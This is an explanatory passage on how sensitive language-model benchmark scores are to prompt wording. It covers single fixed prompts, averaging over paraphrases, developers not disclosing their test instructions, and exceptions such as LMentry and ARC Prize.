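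A fixed prompt also makes it easy to compare a new model with old ones without rerunning the old ones, including any that their developers have withdrawn. Jo and Wilson acknowledge the view that benchmarks are engineering tools that need to be simple and standardised so that researchers can try ideas quickly. They accept this use but point out that it still treats differences in wording as noise, and that people often cite the scores later as evidence of general ability.

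Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". It says he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. One of its examples is ImageNet, an image recognition test on which a neural network clearly beat all other methods in 2012. That result started the boom in deep learning, and the large lead under the same conditions mattered much more than the exact score.

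A single prompt can therefore be enough to show that one system is far better than another, as with Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MMLU. But it is a poor basis for choosing between models whose scores differ by a point or two, or for telling a user how often a model will be right.

An evaluator can also average over wordings without extra runs. To estimate the averages of the four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues picked one paraphrase at random for each item and ran the whole set that way. They repeated this 20 times, but even one such run doesn't depend on a single instruction, and it takes about as much compute as an ordinary run. Scores remain comparable if everyone uses the same published selection of paraphrases. But each item is still marked only once, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model contradicts itself across wordings.

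### What developers and leaderboards publish

Jo and Wilson wrote in 2026 that nearly all current evaluations report simple averages and that benchmarks almost always use one wording per question. They offer this as a general judgement and don't count how many developers or leaderboards do otherwise. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the instructions used in testing. Withholding the instructions can keep a test from leaking into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether two companies used comparable prompts.

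There are exceptions. LMentry reports an average over three instructions per task, and Princeton's reliability dashboard shows how much accuracy agents keep when their instructions are reworded. ARC Prize publishes results from two harnesses, which shows the effect of the test set-up but not of the wording.

Three instructions are a small sample when scores vary as much as they do on LMentry. For the four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instructions scored higher than the average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the difference averaged 21 points.
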